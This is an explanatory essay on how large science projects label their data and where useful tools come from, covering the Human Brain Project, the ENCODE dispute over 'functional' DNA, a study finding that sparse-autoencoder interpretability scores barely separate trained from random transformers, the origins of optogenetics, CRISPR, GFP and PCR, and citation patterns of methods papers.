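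EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users at the end of the project, by the project's own count. That is about €72,000 of EU money per user, although the money also paid for a decade of research. The usage figures suggest that users value the atlas and the data. About 1,500 people a month used the human brain atlas in 2024, and researchers ran some 70,000 searches for data and other resources. Similarly, thousands of papers have cited the Allen Institute's brain atlases, according to Fairhall, and even Dayan had wanted a database.

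Yves Frégnac, who had criticised the project in 2014 while remaining a member, was less impressed than the reviewers. In an article carried by Redian News, he says, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," and calls the project's scientific output "fragmented and mosaic-like."

### No question, or poor management?

Theil (2015), in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, asked whether the managers or big science itself was at fault. Critics of the science complained more specifically that the simulation had no question to answer. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that it had no biological hypotheses to test. A question also helps modellers decide what to leave out. Someone studying a drug may need to simulate molecules, according to Nautilus, while someone studying how networks produce thought may be able to ignore them. Without a question, modellers have no obvious place to stop adding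 detail. Eve Marder told Nautilus that such a model would end up "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". Perfect accuracy would not have solved the problem either, since a trained neural network is an exact simulation of itself and still needs explaining.

Frégnac and Laurent also provide most of the evidence for poor management. The Commission had given nearly all the power over design and decisions to one university and three lead scientists, two of whom worked there. Some partners had not seen the draft agreement for the next phase. By contrast, the graphene flagship put the leaders of all its sub-projects on its board and caused little controversy. Management may help explain the difference, but graphene researchers may also have found it easier to agree on their goals.

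Blue Brain helps separate the two explanations. It had one director, was based mainly at one institution, and did not have to hold together a consortium of rival laboratories. It still produced a model that matched many recordings without explaining what the tissue does. Better management of the Human Brain Project might have prevented the boycott and kept the experimental laboratories, whose data the simulation needed, but it probably would not have produced an explanation either.

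The Human Brain Project's more successful parts also suggest that the simulation's lack of a purpose mattered more. The epilepsy models are meant to solve a medical problem. The atlas tests no hypothesis, but its makers knew what it should contain and who would use it. Supporters of the simulation often compared it to the Human Genome Project, which also had critics. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and that its obstacles were mostly technological. Markram's team had no clear way to tell when a simulated brain was good enough.

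## Labelling a whole genome: the ENCODE dispute over function

Unlike Markram's team, the biologists in ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, had a clear rule for deciding which stretches of DNA to count as functional, but other biologists thought it was the wrong rule. The project began in 2003 as a follow-up to the Human Genome Project and aimed to find every functional element in human DNA. By late 2012, when it published 30 papers at once, it had 442 members at 32 institutes and a budget of about $288 million.

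### How ENCODE reached 80%

Little more than 1% of the genome codes for proteins. Cells also need DNA that controls when genes are active, and this regulatory DNA tends to have recognisable chemical signs. Proteins called transcription factors attach to it, and the proteins it winds around, called histones, carry particular chemical marks. It is also often loosely packed, so enzymes can cut it easily. ENCODE's laboratories looked for these signs across the genome, and also for RNA, which cells make by copying DNA.

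*An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) presented 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types. It defined a functional stretch of DNA as one that encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". One signature in one cell type was enough, and 80.4% of the genome qualified.

| Evidence | Share of the genome |
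|---|---|
| Any of the signs | 80.4% |
| Copied into RNA | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Any sign except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Loosely packed DNA | 15.2% |
| Bound by a transcription factor or similar protein | 8.1% |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to the total. The largest contributions came from RNA and histone marks, which are the weakest evidence of what a stretch of DNA does. Most of the DNA copied into RNA lay in or near known genes, often in introns, which cells cut out of the RNA before using it to make a protein.

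Counting any sign in any cell also makes the total grow with the amount of data. If a useless stretch of DNA has a probability *q* of showing a sign in one dataset, its probability of showing at least one sign in *k* independent datasets is

*1 − (1 − q)ᵏ*

With *q* at only 1%, 161 independent datasets would be enough to label 80% of useless DNA as functional. ENCODE's datasets were far from independent, so this is not an estimate of its error. Ewan Birney, who led the analysis, predicted in National Geographic's *ENCODE: the rough guide to the human genome* that "80 percent will go to 100 percent" once researchers had studied every type of cell. He expected the extra data to reveal more functions, but by the same logic the share would also rise if the extra activity had no purpose.

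The consortium checked that its signals were reproducible. That guards against faulty measurements, but a protein may attach to the same useless stretch of DNA every time because it resembles the protein's usual target.

### An effect, or a reason for being there

Birney (2012), in *encode my own thoughts*, wrote that no single definition of "functional" works for every conversation, and that ENCODE had chosen "specific biochemical activity" for practical reasons. Philosophers of biology distinguish two senses of the word. A part's causal role is what it contributes to the working of a larger system, and its selected effect is what natural selection has kept it for. In *On the immortality of television sets* (2013), Dan Graur and colleagues gave the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, though animals have hearts because of the pumping.

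Graur and colleagues accused ENCODE of using "function" in the causal-role sense, when biologists normally mean the selected effect. They also said ENCODE was wrong to infer that DNA copied into RNA is functional just because functional DNA is often copied into RNA. According to Science News' *Reports of junk DNA's 'demise' were based on junky logic*, they thought this error affected every function ENCODE assigned.

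The television sets in Graur and colleagues' title refer to an argument about mutation. Copying errors gradually ruin any sequence unless selection removes the individuals who carry the damaged versions. Graur and colleagues estimate that selection protects less than 10% of the genome. If 80% is functional, then at least 70% must have functions that no mutation can harm, like a television that never needs repair. This is a strong argument against the claim that 80% of the genome has functions that matter to survival, but it does not count against the claim that 80% is biochemically active, which is what ENCODE had measured.

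Genome size has little to do with how complex an organism seems. Some lungfish have at least 30 times as much DNA as people, while a pufferfish has an eighth as much as people but roughly as many protein-coding genes. In *Is junk DNA bunk?*, Ford Doolittle (2013) asked what ENCODE's methods would find in a genome much larger than ours. If they found about the same number of functional elements, the rest of that genome would look like junk, meaning DNA whose sequence does nothing for the organism. If the number grew with the genome, lungfish might be more complex than people, they might spread the same functions over more DNA, or the methods might count many sites that make no difference to the animal. Doolittle's critique of ENCODE emphasizes the last of these explanations.

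Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, replied that some very large genomes consist partly of extra copies of whole sets of chromosomes. They also called the usual evidence from selection circular. Researchers look for DNA that has changed more slowly than useless DNA, and they often estimate how fast useless DNA changes from the remains of old transposons, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. If some of those remains have functions, that estimate is too slow and the method misses other functional DNA. This could make estimates of how much of the genome is functional somewhat too low, but the error would have to be very large to explain the gap between 10% and 80%.

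### What selection protects

Comparisons between mammals suggest that about 5% of the genome has been under strong selection in many species. In the consortium's main reply to its critics, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) cited methods that raise this estimate to between 12% and 15%, for instance by allowing for regulatory DNA that moves during evolution. Studies of human populations suggested that selection in more recent lineages may protect another 4% to 11%. The upper ends of the two ranges add up to only 26%, though Kellis and colleagues expected the figures to rise with more data.

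*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* puts the usual range of estimates lower, at 3% to 15%. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, cite estimates that perhaps 90% of human DNA contributes nothing to fitness through its sequence. An older argument from mutation rates gives a ceiling of about 20%, because people could not survive the harmful mutations if much more of their DNA had to stay intact.

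These methods can miss DNA that matters, as Kellis and colleagues show with haemoglobin. Humans make one form of haemoglobin before birth and another afterwards. A short stretch of DNA helps switch off the genes for the fetal form in adults, but it shows almost no sign of selection across mammals, partly because only primates make this switch. Researchers found it by looking at which proteins bind to it. They can also learn little from selection about what a stretch of DNA does, or in which cells.

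However, Kellis and colleagues conceded much about the biochemical evidence. They wrote that biochemical signs are often a consequence of function rather than its cause. Many of ENCODE's labels therefore did not establish even a causal role. The transcription factor GATA1 is essential at some of the sites it binds in developing red blood cells, but researchers can detect no effect at many others. About 70% of the DNA covered by one well-measured class of RNA produces less than one copy per cell, and nobody could tell which of these rare copies were noise. Stronger signals deserved more confidence because they tended to come from better-conserved DNA.

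By 2014, the consortium's position was much closer to its critics' than the headlines of 2012 had been. Kellis and colleagues recommended combining biochemical signs, evidence of selection and experiments that alter the DNA. Such experiments have limits too, since deleting even a large, well-conserved stretch of DNA sometimes has no visible effect on the animal. In a letter later that year, *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle*, Kellis and Wold (2014) agreed that distinguishing causal roles from selected effects was useful, and pointed out that variants in both kinds of DNA can influence disease.

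### What random DNA does in a cell

Much of the argument was about how often DNA with no function shows the same signs, which ENCODE had not measured. Mike White, a geneticist, argued in The Finch and Pea's *ENCODE Media FAIL (or, Where's the Null Hypothesis?)* (2012) that such DNA would still be active, because a large genome must contain many stretches that attract proteins by chance. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, proposed a "Random Genome Project" to test this, described in The Finch and Pea's *Random Genome, Naked Genome* (2012). Biologists would make a genome with a random sequence and see how much apparently functional activity it produced. This would be a null control, a test of a method on material known to lack what the method is meant to detect.

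If a method labels a share *p* of the real genome and a share *q* of random DNA, and never misses functional DNA, the share that is really functional is

*f = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)*

With *p* at 80%, the estimated functional share of the genome depends almost entirely on *q*. It would be 80% if random DNA never showed a sign, and about 9% if 78% of random DNA showed one.

In 2013, White and colleagues published an experiment that tested thousands of short DNA sequences, including random ones, in mouse retinas. They attached each sequence to a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to measure. About 1,300 of the sequences were stretches that a transcription factor called Crx binds in the mouse genome. Random DNA affected the reporter often enough for White (2013) to conclude, in *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis*, that "most DNA will look functional at the biochemical level".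 But the sequences that Crx binds in the genome activated the reporter strongly, while unbound stretches with just as many copies of its target motif did not. The binding map was therefore informative about function, and the controls showed how much more informative it was than a search for motifs.

Camellato and colleagues (2024) came closer to Eddy's proposal. They synthesised about 101,000 bases of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1* in reverse order. This kept simple properties such as the proportions of the four bases but destroyed the genes and regulatory signals. They put the forward and backward versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells. Yeast copied both versions widely into RNA. The mouse cells did not copy the backward version at all and covered it with histone marks typical of silenced DNA. Eddy discussed the contrast in *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes*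 (*Nature*, 2024).

The mouse result partly supports ENCODE. If mammalian cells silence meaningless DNA by default, the RNA they make from the rest of the genome is less likely to be accidental. But ENCODE also mapped silencing marks, so the silent backward sequence could also have counted as functional under the 2012 definition. Kellis and colleagues report that marks of this type cover more than half the genome. The experiment tested one sequence in one type of mammalian cell, and much human junk DNA differs from that sequence because old transposons may still carry remnants of the signals that once made them active. The experiment therefore doesn't give a single value of *q* for the genome, and *q* probably differs considerably between RNA and histone marks.

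### The maps without the headline

Eddy (2013) subtitled *The ENCODE project* "missteps overshadowing a success". The success was the data. Kellis and colleagues called the public maps "far more important than any interim estimate" of how much of the genome is functional, and on this point they were probably right. Most genetic variants linked to common diseases lie outside protein-coding genes. A researcher with such a variant can use the maps to check whether it falls in a likely regulatory region and in which cell types that region is active, then test it. More than half of the enhancers, or gene-activating regions, that ENCODE predicted in 2012 worked when researchers tested them in the laboratory. That success rate is high enough to be useful for choosing experiments, but far too low to treat every label as established.

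*Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, published in 2020, tightened ENCODE's terms by requiring a biochemical activity to have a "mechanistic role" in regulation. Its registry of candidate regulatory elements covers 7.9% of the human genome, about a tenth of the share in the 2012 headline. ENCODE's measurements can also be used without deciding whether an activity has a purpose. Google DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaGenome partly on ENCODE data. The model, announced in 2025, predicts how a change in DNA will alter the activity a laboratory would measure.

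### Labels for an untrained network

Interpretability researchers have a catalogue of their own to label. An SAE can produce tens of thousands of features, and the largest produce millions, too many for people to examine. Researchers therefore collect passages of text on which a feature is active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To grade the description, they often use a test called fuzzing. A language model sees passages with some words marked and has to judge, from the description alone, whether those are the words on which the feature was active. The usual score is

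*AUROC = probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above a wrongly marked one*

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null control on this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested the trained models, versions saved before any training, and versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In one set of this last kind, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word at the input. None of the randomised networks could predict text.

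For every version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million words and pieces of words. Each SAE had 64 features for every number in the activations, or about 262,000 for the largest model, and used 32 features at a time. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and grade the descriptions. When they also tested a trained model with each word's embedding replaced by fresh random noise, the feature descriptions scored close to chance.

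The randomised networks did much better than that. In the largest model, their scores overlapped with those of the trained network across the layers. Standard measures of how faithfully an SAE rebuilds the activations were often similar too. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. Another group had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful items, such as particular words, are already rare and distinct in the input.

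A random network can preserve those distinctions. It changes the numbers that represent "Tuesday" into other numbers, but it does so in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues looked for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words:

*H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ*

Here *pₜ* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word *t*, counted over the passages where the feature is most active. A feature active on only one word scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight words scores 3. In trained networks the typical score rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in the random networks it stayed low. But the noise control also scored high, so a high score alone does not show that a feature is abstract.

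The paper first circulated as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later title makes a narrower claim, about the metrics, and the evidence supports it, at least for one family of models, one body of text and small samples of features. The text also says that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

### How far the ENCODE comparison goes

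Heap and colleagues warn against much the same inference, though they do not compare their work with ENCODE. A description such as "active on the word Tuesday" can be accurate even in a random network, just as a protein can bind a useless stretch of DNA. An accurate description therefore does not show that the network learned the feature or uses it. A catalogue of a million well-described features might contain many that reflect only the text. In 2014 the consortium recommended publishing the strength of the evidence with each label and confirming a function by changing the component. Both recommendations apply fairly directly to interpretability.

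The two null controls test different things, however. Eddy wanted to put meaningless DNA into a working cell, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the entire network, so nothing in it worked. Putting random features into a trained network would be closer to Eddy's control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does something similar by fixing parts of the SAE at random values while using real activations, and finds that the resulting features are almost as interpretable as those of a fully trained SAE. This casts doubt on how much the SAE's training adds to interpretability scores, which is a separate question from whether the network has learned anything.

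Interpretability researchers also have better ways to establish what a label means. Biologists have to infer past selection by comparing living species, but Pythia's developers saved copies of the models during training, so anyone can check when a feature appeared and whether the network's predictions came to depend on it. Removing a feature and measuring the change over thousands of prompts is far cheaper than deleting DNA from thousands of mice, although the result can still mislead if another part of the network takes over the feature's role, as happens with redundant DNA. The random-network control takes about as much work as training and labelling a second SAE, whereas biologists waited 12 years after Eddy's proposal for the experiment that put a backward gene in a mouse cell.

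## Where transformative tools came from

The genome project, the BRAIN Initiative and ENCODE were planned from the start, but several of the tools biologists use most came from research on something else, such as how algae find light or why a jellyfish glows. In *Premio Nobel de Fisiología o Medicina 2026*, the cell biologist Torres-Fernández (2026) draws the usual lesson, crediting optogenetics to research done out of curiosity. The histories only partly support the stronger conclusion, drawn by some scientists, that nobody can plan a transformative tool.

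### From algae to neurons

Optogenetics depends on light-sensitive proteins from microbes. Dieter Oesterhelt and Walther Stoeckenius described the first of these, bacteriorhodopsin, in 1971. It comes from a salt-loving microbe and uses light to pump protons out of the cell. Other biologists wanted to know how single-celled algae steer by light, which botanists had studied since the nineteenth century. In 1984 Kenneth Foster's group restored blind algae's responses to light by giving them retinal, the light-absorbing part of such proteins, which suggested that algae use a related protein.

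In *From channelrhodopsins to optogenetics*, Hegemann and Nagel (2013) describe how they found channelrhodopsin. Peter Hegemann's group had recorded electrical currents in an alga that followed a flash of light so quickly that the light sensor and the ion channel had to be closely linked. The group then tried for years to purify the protein, without success. In 2001 one of its members, Suneel Kateriya, found two promising sequences in a database of algal DNA. Georg Nagel had already used frog eggs to measure how voltage affects bacteriorhodopsin's pumping, and he now put the algal genes into frog eggs too. Both genes coded for channels that light opens directly. The team published channelrhodopsin-1 in 2002 and channelrhodopsin-2 in 2003.

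The second of these papers, *Channelrhodopsin-2, a directly light-gated cation-selective membrane channel* (Nagel, Szellas and colleagues, 2003), was already partly about a tool. The researchers mainly wanted to know what the protein does in the alga, but they also put it into human kidney cells. There, blue light changed the voltage across the cell membrane by tens of millivolts, which can be enough to make a neuron fire. They recommended the protein as a "powerful tool" for changing this voltage.

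Neuroscientists had long wanted such a tool. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that they needed to control one type of brain cell while leaving the others unaltered. In a 1999 lecture, quoted in *State-of-the-Art Techniques to Causally Link Neural Plasticity to Functional Recovery*, he proposed light as the ideal signal. He thought biologists might engineer cells to respond to it, although this seemed "rather farfetched". Torres-Fernández calls Crick the prophet of optogenetics. Crick described what the tool should do but did not know which molecule could do it.

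*The Birth of Optogenetics* (Boyden, 2011) does not mention Crick. It dates Boyden's project to the spring of 2000, when he and Karl Deisseroth were students at Stanford looking for a way to control one type of neuron. They first thought of attaching magnetic beads to channels that open when stretched, so that a magnetic field could pull the channels open. Boyden soon came to prefer microbial proteins and asked another laboratory for the gene for one, but became too busy with his thesis to use it. In late 2003 he and Deisseroth returned to the bead idea. Around that time Boyden read the channelrhodopsin-2 paper, and in March 2004 Deisseroth obtained the gene from Nagel. On 4 August, the first neuron Boyden tested fired in response to blue light. They published the result a year later, with Nagel as a co-author.

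Channelrhodopsin-2 was a lucky choice of molecule. In 2002 Gero Miesenböck's laboratory had made neurons respond to light with three fly genes, but *Molecular Tools for Targeted Control of Nerve Cell Electrical Activity* reports that those neurons took from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds to react. Channelrhodopsin-2 requires only one short gene and opens in about a fifth of a millisecond, and mammalian brains happen to contain the retinal it needs. But Nagel and colleagues estimated that each channel passes only about 30,000 ions a second. That current is too small to measure, so the tool works only because neurons tolerate a great many copies of the channel.

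Researchers then turned to deliberate engineering. Boyden's laboratory searched other microbes for proteins that silence neurons, and in 2008 found a class that could shut neurons down completely in awake animals. Boyden calls this kind of search "systematized luck". *From microbial membrane proteins to the mysteries of emotion* (Deisseroth, 2021) describes changing a single amino acid in a channelrhodopsin that responds to red light. The altered protein helped researchers control individual cells in a living brain.

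Optogenetics might have arrived sooner, though probably by closer to ten years than thirty. Boyden's group discovered that bacteriorhodopsin itself silences neurons reasonably well, so he suggests that neuroscientists could perhaps have used such proteins decades earlier. But biologists in the 1970s had no practical way to put a microbe's gene into a neuron, and Nagel and his colleagues first reported bacteriorhodopsin working in an animal cell in 1995. Once the channelrhodopsin-2 paper appeared, at least five laboratories showed within about three years that the protein worked in nerve cells or living animals, so neuroscience would almost certainly have had optogenetics by 2006 without Boyden and Deisseroth.

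Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. The press release quoted in Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) credits Hegemann and Nagel with discovering the protein and Deisseroth with turning it into a switch for nerve cells. Torres-Fernández's moral fits the discovery well but not the switch, which Boyden and Deisseroth had been trying to build in various ways for four years.

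### Repeats in bacterial DNA

CRISPR gene editing took longer to develop and involved more people with different aims. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues were studying a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* that affects the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. *Understanding on CRISPR/Cas9 mediated cutting-edge approaches for cancer therapeutics* reports that they found five copies of a 29-letter sequence at one end of the gene, separated by 32-letter spacers. They did not know what the repeats were for. Francisco Mojica, a Spanish doctoral student, found similar repeats while studying how another microbe tolerates salt. According to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*, he searched the literature by hand and found Ishino's paper.

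In 2005 three groups independently noticed that some of the spacers matched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. This suggested that the spacers were records of past infections. Philippe Horvath and colleagues provided the first experimental evidence for this in 2007. Horvath worked for Danisco, a company that sold bacterial cultures for making yoghurt and cheese. Viruses can ruin these cultures, and the practical aim of his research was to protect the bacteria, not to edit genes.

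A bacterium copies its spacers into RNA, which guides a cutting protein to any matching DNA. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could choose where one such protein, Cas9, cuts DNA by changing the RNA. They also simplified the system by joining two bacterial RNAs into one. Within months, several groups were using it to edit genes in human cells.

They moved so fast because biologists already wanted to cut DNA at chosen places. Since the 1990s they had been building proteins called zinc-finger nucleases to do this, but each new target required a new protein. With CRISPR, a researcher only had to order a new piece of RNA. Doudna and Charpentier won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2020, although *Perspectives of RNAi, CUADb and CRISPR/Cas as Innovative Antisense Technologies* notes that it is difficult to credit the discovery to any one person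 or team.

### A jellyfish and a hot spring

Osamu Shimomura wanted to know how the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* makes light. In 1962 he and his colleagues reported a protein that glows blue and mentioned a second one that glows green, now called green fluorescent protein (GFP). For the next thirty years, GFP mainly interested people who studied glowing animals. Douglas Prasher thought it could label other proteins, and copied its gene in 1992. Martin Chalfie studied touch in the transparent worm *C. elegans* and wanted to see which of its cells use a particular gene. He had heard about GFP at a seminar, obtained the gene from Prasher, and reported in 1994 that bacteria and worms carrying it glowed green.

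*Protein design accelerates the development and application of optogenetic tools* credits Chalfie's and Satoshi Inouye's groups with establishing GFP as a marker of gene activity. The researchers were lucky again, because the protein becomes fluorescent without any other component from the jellyfish. Roger Tsien then deliberately altered GFP to make it brighter and produce other colours.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the method for copying DNA, reversed this order, because its inventors had the tool before they had the right natural material. Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983 while working for Cetus, a biotechnology company. Each cycle heats the DNA to separate its two strands and then uses an enzyme to build a new partner for each strand. If every strand is copied, one molecule becomes, after *n* cycles,

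*2ⁿ*

Thirty cycles produce about a billion copies. But the heat destroyed the enzyme Mullis and his colleagues were using, so they had to add more every cycle.

The Cetus scientists developing the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) needed a DNA-copying enzyme that could survive near-boiling water, and other researchers had already found one. Thomas Brock wanted to know what lives in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, and in 1969 he and Hudson Freeze described a bacterium from them, *Thermus aquaticus*. Another group purified its DNA-copying enzyme in 1976. The Cetus scientists adopted the enzyme and published the improved method in 1988, after which a machine could run the whole reaction unattended.

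| Tool | First finding | Key step | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optogenetics | Light-driven pump in a microbe (1971) | Channelrhodopsin-2 described (2003) | Light makes neurons fire (2005) |
| CRISPR | Repeats in *E. coli* (1987) | Role in immunity shown (2007) | Cas9 cuts chosen DNA (2012) |
| GFP | Green protein in a jellyfish (1962) | Gene copied (1992) | Marker in living cells (1994) |
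| PCR with a heat-stable enzyme | Hot-spring bacterium (1969) | Enzyme purified (1976) | Automatic copying (1988) |

These tools took 19 to 34 years to develop after the first finding. For optogenetics, CRISPR and GFP, the last step took two to five years, because people who wanted the tool were ready to use the molecule as soon as they understood it or could obtain its gene. For the heat-stable enzyme, it took 12 years, mostly because nobody had yet invented the method that needed it.

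### Tools built to order

Other important tools, such as Neuropixels probes, came from teams that knew from the start what they were trying to build. Neuroscientists at several institutes worked with engineers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, and published the probe's design in 2017. Each probe has 960 recording sites on a shank one centimetre long and thinner than a human hair, and can record from 384 of them at once. The team did not need to discover anything new about neurons. Researchers had recorded from single neurons with metal electrodes since the 1950s, and chip-makers already knew how to pack circuits into a small space.

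Engineered calcium sensors needed more trial and error. In 2001 Junichi Nakai and colleagues joined a rearranged GFP to a protein that changes shape when it binds calcium, so that cells glow more brightly when calcium enters. Early versions were too weak to show single spikes reliably. A team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia made hundreds of variants, tested them in cultured neurons and kept the best. By 2013 the team had sensors that could detect single spikes in some neurons of living mice, and later rounds produced faster ones.

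Screening more variants makes a lucky find more likely, for the same reason that ENCODE's total rose as datasets accumulated. If each variant independently has a 1% chance of being a clear improvement, a team that tests 100 variants has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a team that tests 400 has a 98% chance. The team doesn't have to know in advance which change will work, but it does need a quick way to test for improvement. If the test measures the wrong thing, a larger screen makes the team more likely to choose the wrong variant. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks suggest that the usual scores for sparse autoencoders have this problem.

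High-throughput DNA sequencing is harder to classify. NHGRI explicitly requested a new tool when it called for a $1,000 genome, but one of the most successful methods began earlier, in the 1990s, when Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman at Cambridge were using fluorescent labels to watch an enzyme copy single molecules of DNA. They realised the same approach could read a sequence and founded Solexa in 1998 to develop it. The company had a machine on sale by 2006.

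Calcium sensors also have mixed origins, since their fluorescent protein comes from the jellyfish Shimomura studied. The teams that set out to build a particular tool mostly improved on a principle already demonstrated. Planning was much less useful for finding new principles. For example, CRISPR gene editing grew partly out of research on salt-tolerant microbes, which no committee in 1985 would have funded as a way to edit human genes.

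### What famous tools leave out

Like the revolutions Dyson counted, all these cases are successes. The magnetic beads are a rare example of an idea that didn't lead to a tool. Boyden and Deisseroth considered the idea twice, and people know about it only because the two later succeeded with something else. A student who spent two years on beads and then left science would probably not have written a history of the project.

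Curiosity-driven research that led to no tool is just as easy to overlook. Many biologists have sequenced odd stretches of microbial DNA or purified unusual proteins, and most of those findings never became tools. We therefore cannot tell from the famous cases whether curiosity or planning succeeds more often.

Two American studies in the 1960s tried to be more systematic by tracing the many contributions behind each of a chosen set of inventions. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems and about 700 advances that made them possible. It attributed only 0.3% of the advances to research with no practical aim. The National Science Foundation then paid for the TRACES study, which examined five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. It attributed about 70% of the key events to research with no practical aim.

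Each agency got an answer that suited it. The findings differed partly because the studies chose different inventions and covered different periods. Project Hindsight traced inventions back about 20 years, while TRACES traced them back about 50. Similarly, a history of optogenetics starting in 2000 would mostly describe attempts to control neurons, while one starting in 1878 would mostly describe observations of algae. Both studies also started from inventions that worked, so neither can be used to estimate a success rate.

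A better method is to choose the findings first and then see what came of them. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in 2003. They took 101 papers published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, each containing an explicit promise of a new treatment or means of prevention. By 2002, twenty-seven of the promises had led to a published randomised trial and five to a licensed use, only one of which was widespread. Laboratory tools do not have to pass clinical trials, so their success rate may well be higher. The scientists who made these promises had also already seen a use for their findings, which Ishino and Shimomura had not. A similar study of research tools would have to start with all the instrument grants awarded, or all the proteins first described, in a given year.

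### Who connected the material with the need

Each of the four famous tools began with unplanned raw material, which people with a use in mind then deliberately developed. These cases therefore do not show that tools cannot be planned. A funder who supported only planned tool-building would eventually run short of new materials, but if all funding had gone to curiosity-driven research, it might have taken much longer for anyone to put an algal protein into a neuron.

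Researchers often needed little effort to connect a problem with a suitable molecule. Boyden read a paper about algae, Chalfie went to a seminar, and the Cetus scientists knew of an enzyme that other people had purified years earlier. They could recognise what they needed because they already had what Bickle calls a motivating problem. Crick had a similar problem in mind in 1979 but no suitable molecule.

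Sparse autoencoders have a similar origin. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They showed that a program trained to represent photographs with only a few active elements at a time develops elements resembling those cells. Interpretability researchers later adapted sparse coding to separate concepts that share the same neurons. A team that wants a better interpretability tool could therefore reasonably start by searching neighbouring fields for methods that already work, which takes much less work than inventing one from nothing.

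## What citation data say about methods papers

Histories of famous tools show how a tool can succeed but not how often tools do. Citation databases cover millions of papers, including many that hardly anyone remembers. Several researchers have used them to compare methods papers, which mainly present a technique, an instrument or a program, with papers that present findings or theories. At first the comparison seems to strongly favor tools, but the result depends a lot on how a researcher defines a methods paper.

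### The most-cited papers

In 2014 *Nature* listed the hundred most-cited papers in the Web of Science, which then held about 58 million items. Only three had more than 100,000 citations, according to INSEAD's *top 100 most cited papers* (2014). A 1951 paper by the biochemist Oliver Lowry and three colleagues, on measuring how much protein a solution contains, ranked first. It was already far ahead of every other paper in an index covering 1955 to 1987, according to Pendlebury in *The 4 Most Cited Papers*. IQFY's *The 100 most cited papers of all time* gives it over 300,000 citations in the 2014 list, and the website 1440 gives over 350,000 for 2025.

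Most of the 100 most-cited papers introduced methods that have become standard, though a few reported famous discoveries, according to AcaWiki's *The top 100 papers*. mloss' *A third of the top 100 papers are about software* (2014) counts 21 papers about software and another 12 about methods or statistics that programmers later built into software.

*Nature* updated the analysis in 2025 and added a list of the 25 most-cited papers published since 2000. The top paper introduced residual networks, a way to train neural networks with many more layers. It has between 103,756 and 254,074 citations, depending on the database, and may lead the all-time list by 2030, according to Bela in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*. A 2001 paper on a method for analysing gene activity came second. The University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* reports that the 2017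 paper behind today's language models ranked seventh and a 2012 paper on recognising images ranked eighth. Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* notes that papers on mRNA vaccines, CRISPR and gravitational waves are missing from the list.

The machine-learning papers near the top mostly describe ways to build networks, not instruments for studying them, so their popularity is weak evidence about the demand for interpretability tools.

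### Why authors cite a method

Biochemists who measure protein with Lowry's method cite his paper whether they study muscle, bacteria or cancer, and whatever they find. A discovery mainly attracts citations from people working on the same subject, and authors often stop citing it once it reaches the textbooks. Discoveries compete better with methods for citations within a single field. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) features work on ion channels and on a brain area that responds to faces, as well as Neuropixels probes.

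A tool's citation count is therefore a rough count of its uses. A funder wants to know this, but also how much each user gained, which the count doesn't measure. Many users of Lowry's method could presumably have measured protein another way with a little more trouble. Someone who cites a discovery because it changed their mind may have gained much more from that one paper.

Henry Small's *Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts* (2018) examined the sentences that cite the thousand most-cited papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) reports that the sample contained 646,347 such sentences and that 55% of the cited papers were methods papers. Among the hundred most-cited papers, the share was about 90%. On average, 43% of the sentences citing a methods paper contained the word "using", compared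 with 6% for other papers.

Small, Boyack and Klavans (2019), in *Citations and certainty*, extended this to about a million biomedical papers and counted how many of the sentences citing them contained "may", "could" or "might". The share fell from 5.5% for the least-cited methods papers to about 1% for the most-cited. For other papers, it fell from almost 9% to 5%. Small and colleagues suggest that citation counts partly reflect how certain scientists are of a paper's content.

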